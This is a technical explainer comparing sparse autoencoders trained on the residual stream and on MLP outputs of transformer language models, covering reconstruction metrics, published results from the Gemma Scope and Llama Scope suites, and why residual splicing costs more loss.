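# Sparse dictionaries trained on the residual stream and on MLP outputs: a comparison

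## What do dictionaries trained on the residual stream and on MLP outputs each decompose?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, step by step. One of its main tools for language models is the sparse dictionary. A language model represents each token (a word or a piece of one) as a long vector of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. A sparse dictionary rewrites this vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script.

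A model produces many such vectors, and a researcher has to choose which to decompose. Two common choices are the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole model, and the output of a single MLP layer, which is one of the terms in that sum. Public collections of dictionaries that cover both include *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) for Google's Gemma 2 models, *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) for Gemma 3.

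### The transformer block as a running sum

A transformer, the architecture behind these models, starts by looking up a vector for each token, the embedding. A stack of layers (also called blocks) then works on it. Each layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector and adds it on. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this for a single position as

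r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i), with r(0) the embedding.

Here r(i) is the residual stream after layer i, a(i) is the attention output and m(i) is the MLP output. Attention comes first, so the MLP works from r(i−1) + a(i). Substituting the equation into itself until only the embedding remains gives

r(i) = r(0) + a(1) + m(1) + a(2) + m(2) + … + a(i) + m(i).

After layer 20, then, the stream is a sum of 41 vectors, and the output of that layer's MLP is one of them.

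The term "residual stream" comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it by applying a linear map and write to it by adding a vector. What a layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it by writing the negative. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, and the team saw this as a hint that they perform such cancellation.

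An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the stream therefore carries the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions, plus the attention outputs. A single MLP's output has the same number of dimensions as the stream but carries information from only that layer's neurons.

### Superposition

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network represents more than n features in that space by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular. A feature here is a concept that the model itself represents, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) define a feature roughly as "a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron", and admit that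 this is slightly circular.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the smallest example, three colours in two dimensions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varied how often the features were present. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

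Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also shows up at strength 0.31 along each of its two neighbours. The network can tolerate this if features are rarely present together, and a nonlinear function can filter out much of the noise. Interference is much easier to limit in high-dimensional spaces than in the plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

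These were toy networks, and according to the 2022 paper it is very unclear how much carries over to real ones. The assumption that every feature is a single direction is also too simple. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* cites recent work on features with more complicated geometry, but notes that sparse methods can still recover local structure in them.

### The sparse autoencoder

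If a vector is a sum of a few directions out of a very large set, it should be possible to learn the set from many examples. The usual instrument is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Let x be a vector from the chosen site, so x is either r(i) or m(i). The SAE computes

f = σ(Ex + b) and x̂ = Df + c.

The encoder matrix E and the function σ turn x into a list f of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. The decoder matrix D turns f into x̂, an approximation of x. A latent consists of one entry of f, called its activation value, and the matching column of D, called its decoder direction. There are many more latents than dimensions in x. For example, the smaller dictionaries of He and colleagues have about 32,000 latents for a stream of 4,096 dimensions. Lieberum and colleagues use "latent" to distinguish the learned unit from the feature it may or may not capture, while older papers use "feature"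 for both.

Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a sparsity penalty, and a coefficient λ sets how much accuracy the SAE will give up for a shorter list. The designs differ mainly in σ:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero. Early SAEs combined it with an L1 penalty, the sum of all activation values, which also pushes down the values of latents that ought to be active.
- TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero.
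- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Gemma Scope pairs it with a penalty on the number of active latents.

This standard loss contains nothing about what the model goes on to do with x. An SAE on MLP outputs learns from a pile of m(i) vectors, with no access to the stream they will join, and an SAE on the stream learns from sums without access to the separate terms. (For a select few dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues add a short round of fine-tuning on the model's predictions.)

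### How to measure a reconstruction

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token; lower means sparser. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation μ:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − μ‖².

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and a dictionary that does no better than the mean has an FVU of 1. FVU divides the reconstruction error at a site by the variance at that same site, so 0.2 on the residual stream and 0.2 on an MLP output are equal fractions of different variances.

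Llama Scope's "explained variance" is similar to 1 − FVU, but it divides the squared error by the squared length of x itself, without subtracting the mean. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mean activation has squared length 9, the variance around it is 1 and the squared error is 0.2. FVU is then 0.2, which corresponds to 80% explained, but Llama Scope's measure gives 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. Comparing the two suites' figures therefore requires checking how each was calculated.

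Both measures concern only the vector. To test whether the missing part affects the model's predictions, researchers use splicing, which means running the model on text, replacing the activation at one site with its reconstruction, and then running the remaining layers. Splicing at an MLP output replaces one term of the sum and leaves the other terms already in the stream unchanged, while splicing into the residual stream replaces the entire sum. The resulting rise in the model's next-token prediction loss is the delta loss. In an early example, from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) spliced a reconstruction into the stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, and perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the delta loss was about 0.47.

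### MLP output and MLP activations

In the literature, "MLP dictionary" can mean a dictionary trained on MLP activations or one trained on MLP outputs, and the difference matters for any comparison with the residual stream. An MLP first expands its input vector into a longer list of neuron values, called the activations, and then projects them down to the width of the stream to produce its output. In a layer with four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, many different patterns of neuron values produce exactly the same output. Neither a dictionary trained on MLP outputs nor any later layer can distinguish these patterns.

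The nonlinear function inside the MLP acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to align with single neurons and makes the neurons what researchers call a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, at least in principle, because rotating it and every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. The MLP output is in the same space as the stream, and Arora and colleagues point out that it also lacks a privileged basis. Training may still make the stream's coordinates somewhat special, but Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random directions.

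The best-known early SAE work, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023), trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on the activations of the 512 MLP neurons in a one-layer transformer. Each latent's direction is a combination of neurons, so the researchers had to multiply the Arabic-script latent's direction by the MLP's output weights before they could see how it affected the model's predictions. A dictionary trained on MLP outputs does not need this step.

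Cunningham's team worked mainly on the residual stream in the same year. They also trained dictionaries on activations inside the MLP, with mixed success, because many latents never fired. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough for automatic interpretation. This result comes from the MLP's internal activations and an early training method, so it provides little evidence about dictionaries trained on MLP outputs.

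The later suites all use the MLP's output. Transcoders, a related kind of network, also use it in a sense, since they predict the MLP's output from its input. File names usually show which activations a downloaded dictionary decomposes. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for one set of Gemma 3 dictionaries, uses the labels `resid_post`, `attn_out` and `mlp_out`. Gemma Scope counts layers from 0, so its layer 12 is the thirteenth block.

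### Where normalisation falls

The block equation does not show normalization. Gemma and Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain. Both families apply it to the stream's contents before attention and before the MLP. Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, unlike Llama, also apply it to each one's output before adding that output to the stream.

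In Llama, m(i) is the projected neuron values, so if every neuron in the layer fires twice as strongly, the MLP adds a vector twice as long. In Gemma, the second RMSNorm cancels the doubling, and m(i) stays the same. One neuron's share of m(i) in Gemma therefore depends on all the other neurons, since they enter the divisor. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a note on the architecture, makes this point against the common description of an MLP's output as a weighted sum of fixed neuron vectors, a description that is accurate for Llama but not for Gemma.

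Lieberum and colleagues train their MLP dictionaries after the second RMSNorm, and Gemma Scope 2 does the same. The vector these dictionaries decompose is therefore exactly the one that enters the sum, as it is in Llama Scope. (The attention dictionaries in Gemma Scope are another matter. They use the outputs of the attention heads before the final projection and the RMSNorm, so they do not decompose a(i).)

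SAE training uses its own normalisation, separate from the model's. Activations differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both divide all vectors from one site by a single constant during training, then fold the constant back into the SAE's weights. They also give every decoder direction length 1. As a result, a latent's activation value in a released dictionary is in the model's own units, and values from the residual stream and from an MLP output are on the same scale.

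### A state and a contribution

Suppose the unit vector d represents "this text is in French", and earlier layers have written 6 units along d. In the current layer, attention adds nothing along d and the MLP adds 2, so the residual stream leaves the layer with 8. Suppose also that each dictionary has a latent whose decoder direction is exactly d, and that no other active latent overlaps with it. The residual latent then has an activation of 8, which is the total amount of "French" in the stream at this point, and the MLP-output latent has an activation of 2, which is the amount this MLP added.

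Other histories along the same direction make the difference plainer:

| In the stream before this MLP | Added by this MLP | Residual latent reads | MLP-output latent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | −6 | 0 | 0 |

The residual latent has the same value in the first three cases, so someone who watches only that latent cannot tell whether the current layer detected the French, strengthened an existing signal or had no part in it. The MLP-output latent has a different value in each of the three. Its 0 in the second case is easy to misread, because the stream still holds 8 units of "French" that later layers can use. In the last case, the MLP erases the signal. Latents cannot go below zero, so the MLP-output dictionary needs another latent, with direction −d, to register the erasure, and that latent has a value of 6.

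In practice, researchers train the two dictionaries separately. They may not both learn d, and other latents may take up part of the 8 or the 2. The next layer also reads the stream through an RMSNorm, so 8 units contribute less to its input when the stream vector is long than when it is short.

The unrolled sum is exact, but it doesn't show what would happen if one term changed, because, as *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* stresses, each term depends nonlinearly on the terms before it. The MLP computed its 2 from a stream that already held the 6. If the earlier layers had written nothing along d, the same MLP might have added 5 or nothing, and every later layer would have read a different stream.

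## Which site is harder to reconstruct sparsely?

In published measurements on Google's Gemma models, sparse dictionaries reconstruct the residual stream and MLP outputs about equally well, and in Llama 3.1 8B they reconstruct the residual stream better. One might expect the residual stream to be harder, since it adds up the outputs of many layers and an MLP output comes from only one, so a dictionary limited to, say, 50 active latents per token might recover a smaller share of it. The Llama result, however, relies on a measure that can favour one site for reasons unrelated to the dictionary.

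### Early results

Cunningham and colleagues, the first team to try both sites, found the residual stream easier, concluding in 2023 that their methods were "best suited to the residual stream". Their MLP results concerned neuron values, not MLP outputs. In their MLP dictionaries, dead latents, which never fire, were mostly a problem in the middle and later layers. This was partly because the team had tied the encoder to the decoder, so that each latent detected and wrote the same direction. Tying did not hurt performance on the residual stream, but it did on MLP data, where more latents survived once the encoder had its own matrix. The later suites all train the two matrices separately.

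A year later, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on true MLP outputs as well as on the residual stream, in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In a Gated SAE, one part of the encoder decides which latents are active and another part decides how strongly. The team scored reconstructions by loss recovered:

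loss recovered = 1 − (loss with the reconstruction − normal loss) ÷ (loss with the site set to zero − normal loss).

Loss recovered is 100% for a perfect reconstruction and 0% for one no better than a vector of zeros. At layer 16 of Pythia-2.8B, with 131,072 latents at each site, a residual dictionary with an L0 of 46 recovered 98% of the loss, while an MLP-output dictionary with an L0 of 51 recovered 80%.

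The residual stream has the higher percentage, but the two percentages have very different denominators. Setting the residual stream to zero at that layer destroys the model's predictions and raises the loss from 1.97 to 11.68. Setting the MLP output to zero raises it only to 2.01, because the rest of the stream still gets through. A residual reconstruction can therefore raise the loss far more than an MLP reconstruction and still score higher, as it does here. Rajamanoharan and colleagues warn that this normalisation makes sites hard to compare.

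The 2023 pattern of dead latents does not hold in these runs either. In the pair just described, 38% of the residual latents were alive, against 99% of the MLP-output latents. So many latents died in the team's early runs on Pythia's residual stream that it used much narrower dictionaries for most of its experiments there. In Gemma-7B, nearly all latents of the Gated dictionaries survived at both sites in layer 20, but in layer 27 about a third survived on the residual stream and about one in twenty on the MLP output. The team could find few patterns in which of the runs went wrong. Dead latents seem to depend on the model, the layer and the training recipe at least as much as on the site.

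### Three suites that cover both sites

A fair comparison needs dictionaries of equal width at both sites of the same model, trained on the same text in the same way. Three public suites provide them for every layer. In the table, K stands for 1,024 latents.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Widths at every layer | Activation function | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, by Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Residual stream, MLP output, attention | 16K and 64K (2B); 16K and 128K (9B) | JumpReLU | Gemma 1 pretraining mix: 4 billion tokens at 16K, 8 billion at 64K and 128K |
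| Llama Scope, by He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | The same, plus transcoders | 32K and 128K | TopK, converted to JumpReLU after training | SlimPajama, in documents of up to 1,024 tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2, by McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B | The same, plus transcoders | 16K and 256K | JumpReLU | Gemma 3 pretraining mix |

Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, one for each combination of 32 layers, four positions and two widths. Of these, 64 decompose the residual stream, 64 decompose MLP outputs, and 64 are transcoders. Residual stream and MLP output dictionaries of the same width have the same number of latents per dimension.

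The suites control sparsity differently, which affects how sites can be compared. Lieberum et al. keep the learning rate and batch size the same everywhere and train several dictionaries per site with different sparsity coefficients λ. The resulting L0 depends on the dictionary, so comparing sites requires a curve of error against L0 for each one. He et al. train with a TopK rule at K = 50, then replace it with a threshold that lets 50 latents through on average, so their dictionaries all have nearly the same L0. McDougall et al. choose a target L* and use a penalty proportional to (L0 − L*)², which pushes L0 towards the target from either side. Their targets are 10 and 100 at every layer, and 10, 50 and 150 at four chosen depths.

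In practice, the released dictionaries still vary in target L0. On the download page for Gemma 3 4B, McDougall and colleagues describe "medium" dictionaries as having target L0 values between 30 and 60. One medium dictionary could therefore have twice the target L0 of another, so anyone comparing a residual dictionary with an MLP-output dictionary should check both values first.

The two sites can't be compared at the largest widths, because both Gemma suites include dictionaries with about a million latents only for the residual stream. For Gemma 2 27B, there are only residual dictionaries. Wider dictionaries reconstruct better at the same L0, so comparing the best available dictionary for each site would give the residual stream an advantage due only to width.

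### What the suites found

Lieberum and colleagues plotted FVU against L0 for a middle layer of each model, layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. They describe FVU as roughly comparable across sites, even though delta loss was consistently higher on the residual stream. Comparable FVU at a given L0 means that the same number of active latents recovers about the same fraction of the variance, whether the dictionary reconstructs the residual stream or a single layer's addition to it.

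McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern for Gemma 3, which extends the finding to a second model family. The replication is limited, however, because five of the six researchers also worked on the first suite, and the accompanying plot shows only residual dictionaries for the 1B model.

He et al. reach a different conclusion, writing that residual dictionaries generally outperform those at other positions on all three of their measures: L0, explained variance and delta loss. But their own plots favor MLP outputs on delta loss, where the scale runs up to about 2 for the residual stream and only to about 0.2 for MLP outputs. The explained variance plots do fit the claim, though the two sites overlap heavily. For the 32K dictionaries, the scale runs from about 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream and from about 0.5 to 0.9 on MLP outputs. Explained variance therefore varies much more between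 layers within a site than it typically does between the sites, and the MLP's disadvantage may come mainly from its worst layers.

The TopK dictionaries cannot show whether one site is naturally sparser, because the researchers set L0 to about 50 for all of them. The evidence has to come from the older ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty that the team trained for comparison. For these, the L0 scale stops at about 120 for the residual stream and at about 200 for MLP outputs at the smaller width, which suggests that the MLP dictionaries used more latents.

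### Centred and uncentred variance

Llama Scope's explained variance, unlike FVU, does not subtract the mean activation. This matters when comparing sites, because the mean may make up a much larger part of the vector at one site than at the other.

Let s be the mean's share of the average squared length:

s = ‖μ‖² ÷ average of ‖x‖².

The variance around the mean is then the remaining share, 1 − s, of the average squared length. If both measures average over tokens in the same way, it follows that

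uncentred explained variance = 1 − (1 − s) × FVU.

Suppose the dictionaries at two sites both have an FVU of 0.30, but the mean accounts for 60% of the squared length at the first site and 20% at the second. The centred score, 1 − FVU, is 0.70 at both sites. The uncentred score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.88 at the first and 1 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.76 at the second. The first dictionary therefore appears to be 12 points better, even though both capture the variation between tokens equally well. The gap arises because the uncentred score includes the mean, a constant vector that the decoder's bias term can reproduce without any active latents.

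So the Gemma and Llama findings could both be correct. For that to happen, the mean would have to carry a larger share of the residual stream than of the MLP outputs. There is some reason to expect this. Suppose that each of k layers writes the same constant vector, of squared length b², plus a varying part with variance v that is independent of the other layers. The constant parts line up, so their sum has squared length k²b², while the variances merely add up to kv. The mean's share of the total is therefore

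s = kb² ÷ (kb² + v),

which grows with the number of layers. If b² is a quarter of v, the mean's share is 20% for a single layer and 71% for the sum of ten. Real layers need not behave like this. If their constant parts point in unrelated directions, the share stays at 20% however many layers contribute.

Answering the question requires comparing the squared length of the mean activation at each site with the average squared length, which would be easy to do over a large sample of text. He et al. do not report the mean's share of the average squared length, but their published scores set some limits on it. For the residual dictionaries at layers 7, 15 and 23, they plot explained variance between roughly 0.64 and 0.76. A dictionary can score at least the mean's share by outputting only the mean, so the share at those layers is unlikely to be above about three quarters. It is probably well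 below that, because a score of 0.70 with a share of 60% would give an FVU of 0.75, a poor result for 50 latents chosen from tens of thousands. With a share of 20%, the same score would give an FVU of 0.375.

If both sites have the same FVU, the gap between their uncentred scores is the FVU multiplied by the difference in the mean's share. At an FVU of 0.375, a five-point lead for the residual stream requires the mean's share to be about 13 percentage points higher there. That is plausible, but a 20-point gap in the score would be hard to explain this way.

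The mean could also explain the lower L0 of the older residual dictionaries. He et al. scale activations at every site to the same typical length before training. Where the mean makes up much of that length, less variance is left to reconstruct, so fewer latents reduce the error by enough to outweigh their sparsity penalty, and L0 is lower.

The suites also differ in activation function, but switching between JumpReLU and TopK is unlikely to change which site is harder to reconstruct. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) compared JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31. The dictionaries had 131,072 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens. JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on delta loss at a given L0, and the results were similar at all three sites.

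Differences between the models are a better candidate explanation. Gemma normalises each MLP output, which keeps its length fairly even from token to token. Llama does not, so a few tokens with very long MLP outputs could dominate both the training error and any average that weights tokens by squared length. It is also unclear how He and colleagues averaged over tokens. Their formula is for a single vector, and averaging the ratio over tokens would weight short and long vectors equally, unlike FVU.

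Current evidence doesn't clearly show that either site is harder. The Gemma result deserves more weight because it uses the centred measure and compares whole curves, although its plots of FVU across sites cover one middle layer per model. The evidence that MLP outputs are harder comes from a single model and an uncentred score.

### Cross-layer superposition

He et al. treated the residual stream's advantage in sparse reconstruction as real and suggested that cross-layer superposition causes it. In this idea, which they credit to Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, the model builds up one feature over several layers, so each layer's output contains only a small piece of it. They conjecture that these pieces act as noise when a dictionary trains on a single layer's output.

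Suppose that five MLPs each write 1.6 units along the direction for "this text is in French", plus unrelated material of squared length 10. The French part of each output has a squared length of 1.6² = 2.56, or 20% of the total. When the five outputs are summed, the French parts add up to 8 units, with a squared length of 64, because they point in the same direction. If the unrelated parts are perpendicular to one another, their squared lengths add up to 50, so French makes up 56% of the total. The sum is a cleaner target because the shared signal grows faster than the unrelated parts, just as averaging repeated measurements brings out a faint signal.

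The sparsity penalty strengthens the effect. With the loss used in Gemma Scope, and activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1, a latent whose direction is perpendicular to the others reduces the loss on a token only if its squared activation exceeds λ. At λ = 0.001, a typical setting, it must account for more than a thousandth of the mean squared length. A weak feature could fall below that threshold in every MLP output and still exceed it in the residual stream.

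However, the stream also carries every other feature that earlier layers wrote, including many unrelated to these five MLPs, and the same 50 latents have to represent them all. The conjecture holds only if the gain from adding up the pieces outweighs this crowding. The Gemma findings suggest that, in those models, the gain does not outweigh it by much. If spreading made MLP outputs far noisier than the stream, their FVU should be visibly higher, but Lieberum and colleagues found it roughly comparable. They list cross-layer superposition among the open problems that their suite might help to solve.

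Several experiments could test the idea. The first would recompute the Llama scores with the mean removed, since the gap might disappear and leave nothing to explain. If it remains, one could train dictionaries on the sum of several consecutive MLP outputs and, as a control, on scrambled sums in which each layer's output comes from a different token. Both kinds of sum contain equally many pieces, but pieces of the same feature line up only in the true sums. If cross-layer superposition is the explanation, the true sums should have a lower FVU at the same L0. A more direct test would measure how much each earlier MLP writes along the decoder directions of residual latents. If one layer supplies most of a typical latent's activation, that would count against the conjecture.

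Another test could use the cross-layer transcoders that Gemma Scope 2 includes for the 270M and 1B models. A single latent in these transcoders can contribute to the MLP outputs of several layers, and the lengths of its decoder vectors would show how widely the network spreads the corresponding feature across layers. McDougall and colleagues also cite cross-layer superposition as a reason for giving some transcoders a skip connection, a learned linear path from input to output. The connection lowered FVU at a given L0. This is consistent with features passing through layers in linear form, but the improvement could also come from MLPs being partly linear for some other reason, or from the parameters the skip connection adds.

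### Error along the sequence

Reconstruction error changes with token position differently at the two sites, which average error does not show. Lieberum and colleagues tracked error by token position for 128K dictionaries at the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, all with λ = 0.001. At every site, the error starts close to zero and climbs steeply over the first few tokens. For MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly. For the residual stream, it keeps rising and gradually levels off. For attention dictionaries, it also rises steadily but is nearly flat after 100 tokens. The curves had similar shapes for other models, layers, widths and sparsity settings.

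The team speculates that much of what MLPs do, such as recognising a common sequence of words, involves short stretches of text, so ten tokens may supply all the context they need. Attention can draw on more earlier text as the context grows, and the residual stream contains what attention has brought in.

A test on prompts of ten or twenty tokens measures the MLP dictionary near its worst and the residual dictionary before its error has levelled off. The averages in Gemma Scope come from sequences of 1,024 tokens, where the first tokens have little effect on the average, so they may not predict which dictionary does better on the short prompts common in interpretability experiments. The position curves also hold the dictionary fixed but not the number of active latents, which can change along the sequence.

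He and colleagues measured both quantities on much longer texts, though only for residual dictionaries. They trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens and tested the layer 15 dictionaries on documents of 8,192. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the dictionaries used more latents, with L0 rising from 50 to 55, yet their error was 12% higher than on the training data. That suite has no matching test of MLP outputs, so it is unknown whether their error stays flat at such lengths.

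### How evenly the active latents matter

L0 counts every active latent equally, even if a handful have nearly all the effect. Two dictionaries with the same L0 can therefore differ in how many latents a researcher needs to examine. Lieberum and colleagues measured this with a metric they call the uniformity of active latent importance.

The calculation starts by estimating each latent's effect on the model's prediction. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the activation x, of the score that the model gives to the correct next token, after subtracting the average score over all tokens. A latent with activation fⱼ and decoder direction dⱼ has the estimated effect

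yⱼ = fⱼ × (dⱼ · g).

A latent scores highly if it is strongly active and if its direction is one to which the prediction is sensitive. Dividing the absolute values of the effects by their sum turns them into proportions pⱼ. The entropy of these proportions is S(p) = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, and the uniformity is

r = e^S(p) ÷ (number of latents with a non-zero effect).

The numerator is an effective number of latents. If all the latents have equal effects, the numerator equals their actual number and r is 1. If a single latent has all the effect, the numerator is 1 and r is at its minimum, one divided by the number of latents. For four latents with proportions of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective number is about 2.6 and r is 0.64.

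In the middle layers of the Gemma 2 models, the effect on the prediction became more diffuse as more latents were active. This trend was strongest for residual dictionaries and did not seem to depend on the size of the language model or the width of the dictionary. Raising L0 on the residual stream therefore makes the reconstruction more accurate, but a short list of the most important latents then captures less of the influence on the next token. Even at equal L0 and FVU, the two sites may differ in how many latents are needed to explain a prediction. The measure of diffuseness relies on gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, so removing a strongly active latent altogether can have a different effect from the one predicted from its gradient.

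## Why does replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction cost more loss?

Replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction usually raises a model's loss more than replacing an MLP output with its reconstruction, even when both dictionaries leave the same fraction of the variance at their sites unexplained. The main reason is that the residual stream has far more variance, so the same fraction is a larger error. Lieberum and colleagues found this difference in loss in Gemma 2, and McDougall and colleagues found it in Gemma 3. Neither team gives numerical losses for each site, but older tables for Gemma-7B do.

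### Losses by site

The tables appear in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), an earlier version of the paper in which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues introduced Gated SAEs. Gemma-7B's normal loss on their test text is 2.543. The rows below pair Gated dictionaries of 131,072 latents that have a similar L0.

| Layer | Site | L0 | Delta loss | Rise in loss when the site is set to zero | Loss recovered |
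|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Residual stream | 46 | 0.031 | 13.6 | 99.8% |
| 6 | MLP output | 45 | 0.025 | 0.234 | 89.1% |
| 13 | Residual stream | 64 | 0.064 | 27.8 | 99.8% |
| 13 | MLP output | 67 | 0.009 | 0.045 | 81.2% |
| 20 | Residual stream | 67 | 0.119 | 17.0 | 99.3% |
| 20 | MLP output | 75 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 91.4% |
| 27 | Residual stream | 54 | 0.966 | 9.9 | 90.3% |
| 27 | MLP output | 59 | 0.220 | 23.6 | 99.1% |

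Splicing in the reconstruction raises loss more for the residual stream than for the MLP output in every layer, by a factor of 1.2 at layer 6 and 9.5 at layer 20. This includes layer 27, the model's last, where most dictionary latents are dead. The gap is wider in Pythia-2.8B. At layer 16, the residual stream dictionary, which scored 98% on loss recovered, has a delta loss of 0.19. The MLP output dictionary, which scored 80%, has a delta loss of 0.008, smaller by a factor of 24.

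Splicing in the residual reconstruction also increases loss more at later layers. In Pythia-2.8B, residual dictionaries with an L0 near 50 increase loss by 0.07 at layer 4, 0.16 at layer 12 and 0.63 at layer 28, while comparable MLP-output dictionaries increase it by less than 0.01 at all three. The residual dictionaries are a quarter as wide, and more of their latents die in later layers, which probably explains part of the trend. Dead latents can't explain all of it, because nearly all latents survive at layers 6 to 20 of Gemma-7B and the increase in loss still almost quadruples.

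GPT-2 small, a much older model with 12 layers, behaves similarly. In *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Joseph Bloom (2024) trained a separate dictionary of about 25,000 latents on the stream just before each layer. Splicing in the reconstruction raises the loss from 3.3 to 3.32 at the embedding and to 3.57 just before the last layer, even though the later dictionary has almost five times as many active latents.

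### The size of the error in the stream

Let V be the variance of the residual stream r(i), v the variance of the MLP output m(i), and ρ = v/V.

A residual splice replaces r(i) with r(i) + e, where e is the reconstruction error. By the definition of FVU, the average squared length of e is FVU × V. An MLP splice replaces m(i) with m(i) + e′. Since the stream is a plain sum, this turns r(i) into r(i) + e′, and the average squared length of e′ is FVU × v, or FVU × ρ × V. As a fraction of the stream's variance, the disturbance is

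residual splice: FVU

MLP splice: ρ × FVU.

Suppose that the MLP output has 1/25 of the stream's variance (an invented ratio) and that both dictionaries have an FVU of 0.20. The residual splice then disturbs the stream by 20% of its variance and the MLP splice by 0.8%. The typical lengths of these errors, which scale with the square root of variance, are 45% and 9% of the stream's typical distance from its mean. The residual dictionary would need an FVU of 0.008 to disturb the stream as little as the MLP dictionary does. Even an MLP dictionary that always produced the mean MLP output would disturb the stream by only 4% of its variance.

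Lieberum and colleagues give essentially this explanation, writing that one layer's addition is typically a small fraction of the stream, so an error that is large relative to the addition is small relative to the stream. They do not give a value for ρ, but anyone with the model and a sample of text could measure it.

The ratio ρ should fall with depth. If the embedding and every attention and MLP output were unrelated vectors of equal variance, ρ after k layers would be 1/(2k + 1), which is 1/3 after the first layer and 1/41 after the twentieth. Gemma-7B's gap widens between layers 6 and 20, but it is much smaller than this simple model predicts. Layer 6 is the seventh layer, so the residual splice there should raise the loss about 15 times as much as the MLP splice, but it raises it only 1.2 times as much. This may be because some MLPs write much longer vectors than others, or because the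 two dictionaries differ in FVU, which these tables do not include.

ρ can exceed 1. If an MLP cancels most of what earlier layers added to the stream, its output could have more variance than the stream that results. Something like this may happen in the last layer of Gemma-7B, where deleting the MLP's output raises the loss by 23.6, more than twice as much as deleting the entire stream.

### How the error turns into loss

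For a small error e in the stream, the change in loss is approximately

g · e + ½ eᵀHe,

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. If errors point uphill about as often as downhill, the first term averages out to zero. The second grows with the squared length of the error, so an error with 25 times the squared length and the same mix of directions costs 25 times as much. An error of 20% of the variance is hardly small, so this is only a rough guide.

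The effect of a reconstruction error on the loss depends on the error's direction as well as its length. For instance, an error that only shortens the stream vector has little effect on the next layer, because RMSNorm restores the length before the layer reads it. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) compared several designs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small at the same L0, and found that TopK dictionaries gave a lower loss than the others at a given squared error. When they kept the sparsity fixed and varied only the width, delta loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. We can therefore use FVU and ρ to predict at which site the reconstruction will increase the loss more, but not the exact increase.

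An MLP splice also leaves every other path through the model intact. Suppose the stream contains 6 units of "this text is in French" from earlier layers and 2 from the current MLP. If neither dictionary has a latent for French, the residual splice removes all 8 units, while the MLP splice removes only 2. Later layers can still read the other 6 and may be able to compute the missing part from what remains. After a residual splice, they have no intact source to use, because the reconstruction has also replaced the stream at the other token positions they can attend to.

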